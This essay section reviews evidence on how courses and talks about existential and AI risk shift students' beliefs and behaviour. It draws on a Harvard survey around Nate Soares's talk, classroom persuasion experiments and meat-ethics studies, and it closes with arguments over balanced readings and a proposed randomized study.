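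OpenAI answered Amodei's November essay with a proposal to limit how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Developers would have to prove that they had reliable safeguards before moving up to each new level, starting with people's ability to see and understand what a model is doing. The proposal responds directly to Bostrom's first premise, but it would require a way to measure intelligence. OpenAI suggests measuring how well a model predicts the next piece of text. According to UA.News, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that laboratories calculate this differently, which makes their results hard to compare.

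## What these courses do to students' beliefs

No controlled study seems to have measured how a course on the future of humanity affects its students. The most recent evidence comes from a public event at Harvard that lasted about an hour.

### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed the same survey before and after the event.

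The main question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, if companies develop it largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges. The median rose from the 40–60 per cent range to the 60–80 per cent range, which Kestin and Soares report as 50 and 70 per cent. This overstates the change, because the median can only move by a whole range at a time. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Fifty-four people gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one the second time, and six gave a lower one.

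The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93 to 96 per cent, a difference of two people. The share who strongly agreed rose more, from 73 to 85 per cent.

People who knew little about the subject changed their minds most:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
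| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Before the event, newcomers and experts gave similar estimates. Afterwards, the people who knew least tended to give the highest estimates. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to understand the objections, such as that language models learn from human writing and so may understand human values better. But only two experts changed their answers, and the others may already have heard the arguments.

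The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, so it was unlikely to be typical. Before the talk, its median estimate was ten times the 5 per cent that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. In a poll that year, 70 per cent of American voters agreed with the statement about a global priority, and in a 2024 survey about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates did. Only four of the 89 people were undergraduates, so the results are a poor guide to the effects of a class that students take for credit.

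About 180 people attended, and 40 of them completed only the first survey. If those who disliked the talk were less likely to stay for the second, the results would overstate how much it persuaded the audience.

The study also had no control group, so it can't show how much of the change came from the arguments. People who hear an hour of warnings and then see the same question again can guess which answer the speaker hopes for, and may feel pressure to give it. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that anonymous answers reduce this pressure but don't remove it. A second audience could have served as a control by hearing a sceptic such as Arvind Narayanan, or a talk about something else. It would also have helped if the speaker had not co-written the study.

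### A lecturer who set out to persuade

An older survey did take place in classrooms. Geoff Anders, who was teaching philosophy at a Catholic college, taught two undergraduate classes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most mental work as well as people, for three sessions each. He wanted to convince the students that AGI would kill everyone.

Anders had the students plan on behalf of a machine whose only aim was to become the best possible chess player, and then pointed out flaws in their plans. If a thunderstorm cut the power, the machine would stop, so it needed a backup generator. But people might not want to install one, so it also needed a way to deal with people. The students were working out Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis for themselves. Anders also showed clips from *Terminator 2* and a video of a walking robot, which he chose partly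 because people find it creepy. He tried to hide his own opinion.

Afterwards, the students expected AGI to have a larger and worse effect on the world than they had before. The change was statistically significant, which means that chance alone would rarely produce one so large, but this doesn't show that the argument was good. One reader objected that a competent teacher could make students more afraid of almost any threat the teacher believed in, and suggested control classes on alien invasion or the biblical end times. Anders thought the survey beforehand was enough of a control, though he was interested in the idea of teaching a different threat.

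The reader was right, because a survey beforehand can show that students changed their minds, but not whether they would have been just as easily convinced about aliens. Anders designed and taught the lessons, wanted them to work, and analysed the results himself, without peer review. Another reader found an error in his tables, and correcting it changed some figures but not his conclusions. He said he was testing a method of persuasion, not what students would conclude from an unbiased presentation. His results give some reason to think the method can work, at least for a few days and with one teacher.

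### Whether ethics classes change what people do

Students may also change what they say without changing what they do. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, a draft review of the research, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel discussed two laboratory studies of honesty and two studies of donations to student charities. Together, the studies suggested that ethics teaching had no overall effect on behaviour, but he thought there was too little research to draw a conclusion.

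Schwitzgebel then ran an experiment with two philosophers, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer, a famous advocate of vegetarianism. They expected students who discussed the ethics of meat to buy less of it, while he expected no detectable difference.

In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) divided 1,332 students at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups. One group read a ten-page article against eating factory-farmed meat. The control group read an article in which Singer argues that people should give to effective charities instead of spending money on luxuries. Each group then had one 50-minute discussion.

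The researchers obtained campus food receipts for 495 of the students. Contrary to Schwitzgebel's prediction, the share of purchases of at least $4.99 that contained meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the meat group, while it stayed at 52 per cent in the control group. In a questionnaire, 43 per cent of the meat group said that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the control group.

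However, everyone who led the discussions about meat was a vegetarian, and many students had watched at least part of an optional film about factory farms. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2021), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, therefore used mostly non-vegetarian teaching assistants and showed the film in only about half of the classes. Meat fell from 30 to 23 per cent of purchases by the 113 students with receipts, and barely changed among 226 students who weren't taking the courses. The fall was similar whether or not the teaching assistant was a vegetarian. Opinions changed about as much without the film as with it. Meat purchases seemed to fall less without the film, from 30 to 25 per cent compared with 30 to 21 with it, but the groups were too small to be sure.

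These effects lasted at least several weeks, but the pandemic ended a plan to follow the students for longer. Another study followed economics students at Occidental College for a full academic year. After a class on the climate and health effects of meat, the share of their meals containing meat fell from about 58 to 54 per cent, then slowly returned to roughly its starting level.

So an ordinary class can change behaviour a little, at least for a while. It is hard to say whether a course on the future of humanity could do the same. Schwitzgebel and colleagues chose meat partly because most philosophers who write about it think people should eat less of it, so students who changed were likely to change in the same direction. In a class on population ethics, one student might come to accept the total view while another comes to reject it, and the two changes would cancel out in the average.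 Effects on career choice would also be harder to measure than effects on lunch purchases, because students buy lunch every day but choose a career only a few times in their lives.

Of the lessons in these experiments, Singer's was the closest to a longtermist one, since it also asked students to make sacrifices for distant strangers. It may have backfired, because the students who discussed it were slightly less inclined to avoid spending large amounts on luxuries than those who discussed meat. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that the students may have resented the challenge or better understood how much they would have to give up. The researchers did not measure donations.

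Students' statements were also a poor guide to their behaviour. In the second experiment, students who said they would eat little or no factory-farmed meat for the next month still bought meat in 17 per cent of their purchases, compared with 26 per cent for other students. A higher estimate of the risk from AI may likewise have little effect on how someone votes, donates or works.

### Who chooses the readings

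If one reading and a short discussion can change students' opinions, it matters who chooses the reading. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on existential risk, gave the Princeton seminar a course development grant. A funder can influence what universities teach just by choosing which courses to support. But Princeton's core readings included critics such as Curran and Lazar, which is some evidence that the grant didn't commit the course to the funder's views. The optional readings for the last week included a career guide from 80,000 Hours, an organisation that encourages people to work on these risks.

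The clearest dispute about balance is in the comments on *Introducing the Existential Risks Introductory Course (ERIC)* (2022), in which the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative announced an eight-week non-degree course. The organisers wanted to introduce the subject without explicitly associating it with any philosophy. They hoped to reach new people by leaving out the label of effective altruism, the movement that looks for the ways to do the most good.

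One commenter replied that the course was "almost 100% EA/longtermist", except for just under half of week seven, and asked whether it was meant to be an even-handed introduction or to recruit people. The commenter thought recruitment might do more good through students' careers but would make the course worse by narrowing what it could cover.

The complaint slightly overstates the imbalance, because the first week also included the introduction to *Democratising Risk*. But the organisers allowed five minutes for that reading and 100 for the opening of *The Precipice*. They replied to the complaint that they had not really been aiming for independence from effective altruism and should have said so more clearly. They agreed there was too much reading by Ord and Bostrom and asked for suggestions, as they had already done in the announcement.

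Another reader wanted better sources on climate change, critics of the case for AI risk, and a reply to "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", so that students wouldn't read a possible argument for global surveillance without a rebuttal. The reader accepted that any introductory course has to leave things out.

The complaint about the label is stronger than the one about the readings. Teaching one school of thought for eight weeks is fine if students know that is what they are getting, but students who think they have already heard all sides can't easily look for critics of the one they were taught.

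### Exercises that could help

Teaching methods can also make a course more or less one-sided. In some classes of Simon Friederich's course at Groningen, groups of three to six students agree on written answers to an exercise sheet. In others, students give short presentations or listen to a lecture, sometimes by a guest. Group work lets students argue with each other instead of just listening to the teacher, but one confident person can sway the group. In the second meat experiment, students could pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for a day, and the share who did so ranged from 5 to 79 per cent between classes. In one class, a student stood up and announced a pledge, which seemed to encourage the others.

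Friederich has also designed a test that penalises overconfidence. Students read a list of statements and say how likely each is to be true. Their score on each statement is

(probability given − truth)²,

where truth is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, so a lower score is better. Someone who answers 50 per cent always scores 0.25. Someone who gives a false statement 99 per cent scores 0.98. When Friederich tried the test on students in Munich, about half did worse than if they had answered 50 per cent every time, though he thought it was slightly too hard.

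This is good practice for a subject full of uncertain numbers. But the test covers only statements that the readings can settle, so a student could do very well without encountering a good objection to *The Precipice*, the main textbook.

At Ohio State, the assignments include a podcast script with two characters and a career video. The script could help with balance if students have to give both characters good arguments. The Cambridge commenter's question also applies to a career assignment, which can help a student think about her future or steer her towards a particular cause. Friederich has the impression that a course like his can give students a lasting interest in existential risk and effective altruism and perhaps influence their careers, but he says he has no data to support this.

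### What teachers and students say

The other evidence is testimony, mostly from people who like the courses. At Stanford, Paul Edwards told Stanford News that terrifying possibilities can be "immobilizing", so he and Stephen Luby always discuss solutions alongside problems. One student, Vinjai Vale, said the course had got him interested in the technical and regulatory problems of AI. Another, Rashid Al-Abri, who was still on campus during the pandemic, said he recognised biases he had studied in the course in his social media feeds, and that he now thought about other catastrophes in terms of prevention.

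These stories are encouraging, but a university's news service has little reason to look for students who found a course depressing or soon forgot it.

The writer Rivka Galchen gives a less tidy picture of "Are We Doomed?" at Chicago. In January 2024, Geoffrey Hinton told the class by video that he had timed his life perfectly, because he would die before the end. When someone asked whether safeguards on AI would work, he advised them to be seventy-six. The students laughed, perhaps out of dread, or because they didn't take him seriously, or just because it was a good joke. Galchen notes that people often say the young give them hope, without asking whether the young have any themselves. Daniel Holz designed the course after a low period that followed his research on black holes. He told Galchen that his mood had been better when he first taught it, during the pandemic.

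### A study that could settle it

Universities can best measure a course's effect when more students want to take it than it can hold. Stanford expected about 40 students in 2019 and got almost 100. A university with too many students for a course could assign places by lottery and offer everyone else a different philosophy course, so that the two groups would be similar at the start. A third group could take the same course with readings chosen by critics of longtermism. If students in both versions ended up agreeing with their readings, the choice of readings would matter more than the strength of the arguments.

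Someone other than the teacher should question all three groups before the course and just after it, and again at least a year later because the effect at Occidental faded. The questions should be worded the same way each time, because even a reminder of the long-term future can change how people judge extinction. Students should also have to give the best argument against their own view, and markers shouldn't know which course each student took. To measure behaviour, researchers could give students a small sum to divide between charities and later find out what work they do.

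The study would have to be large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an opinion shift like the one in the second meat experiment, from 37 to 54 per cent, it would need about 135 students in each group. To detect a rise from 5 to 10 per cent in the share of students who go on to work on these risks, it would need about 435 in each group, or 22 classes of twenty. Students in the same class also influence each other, which raises the number needed further, so several universities would probably have to run the study together.
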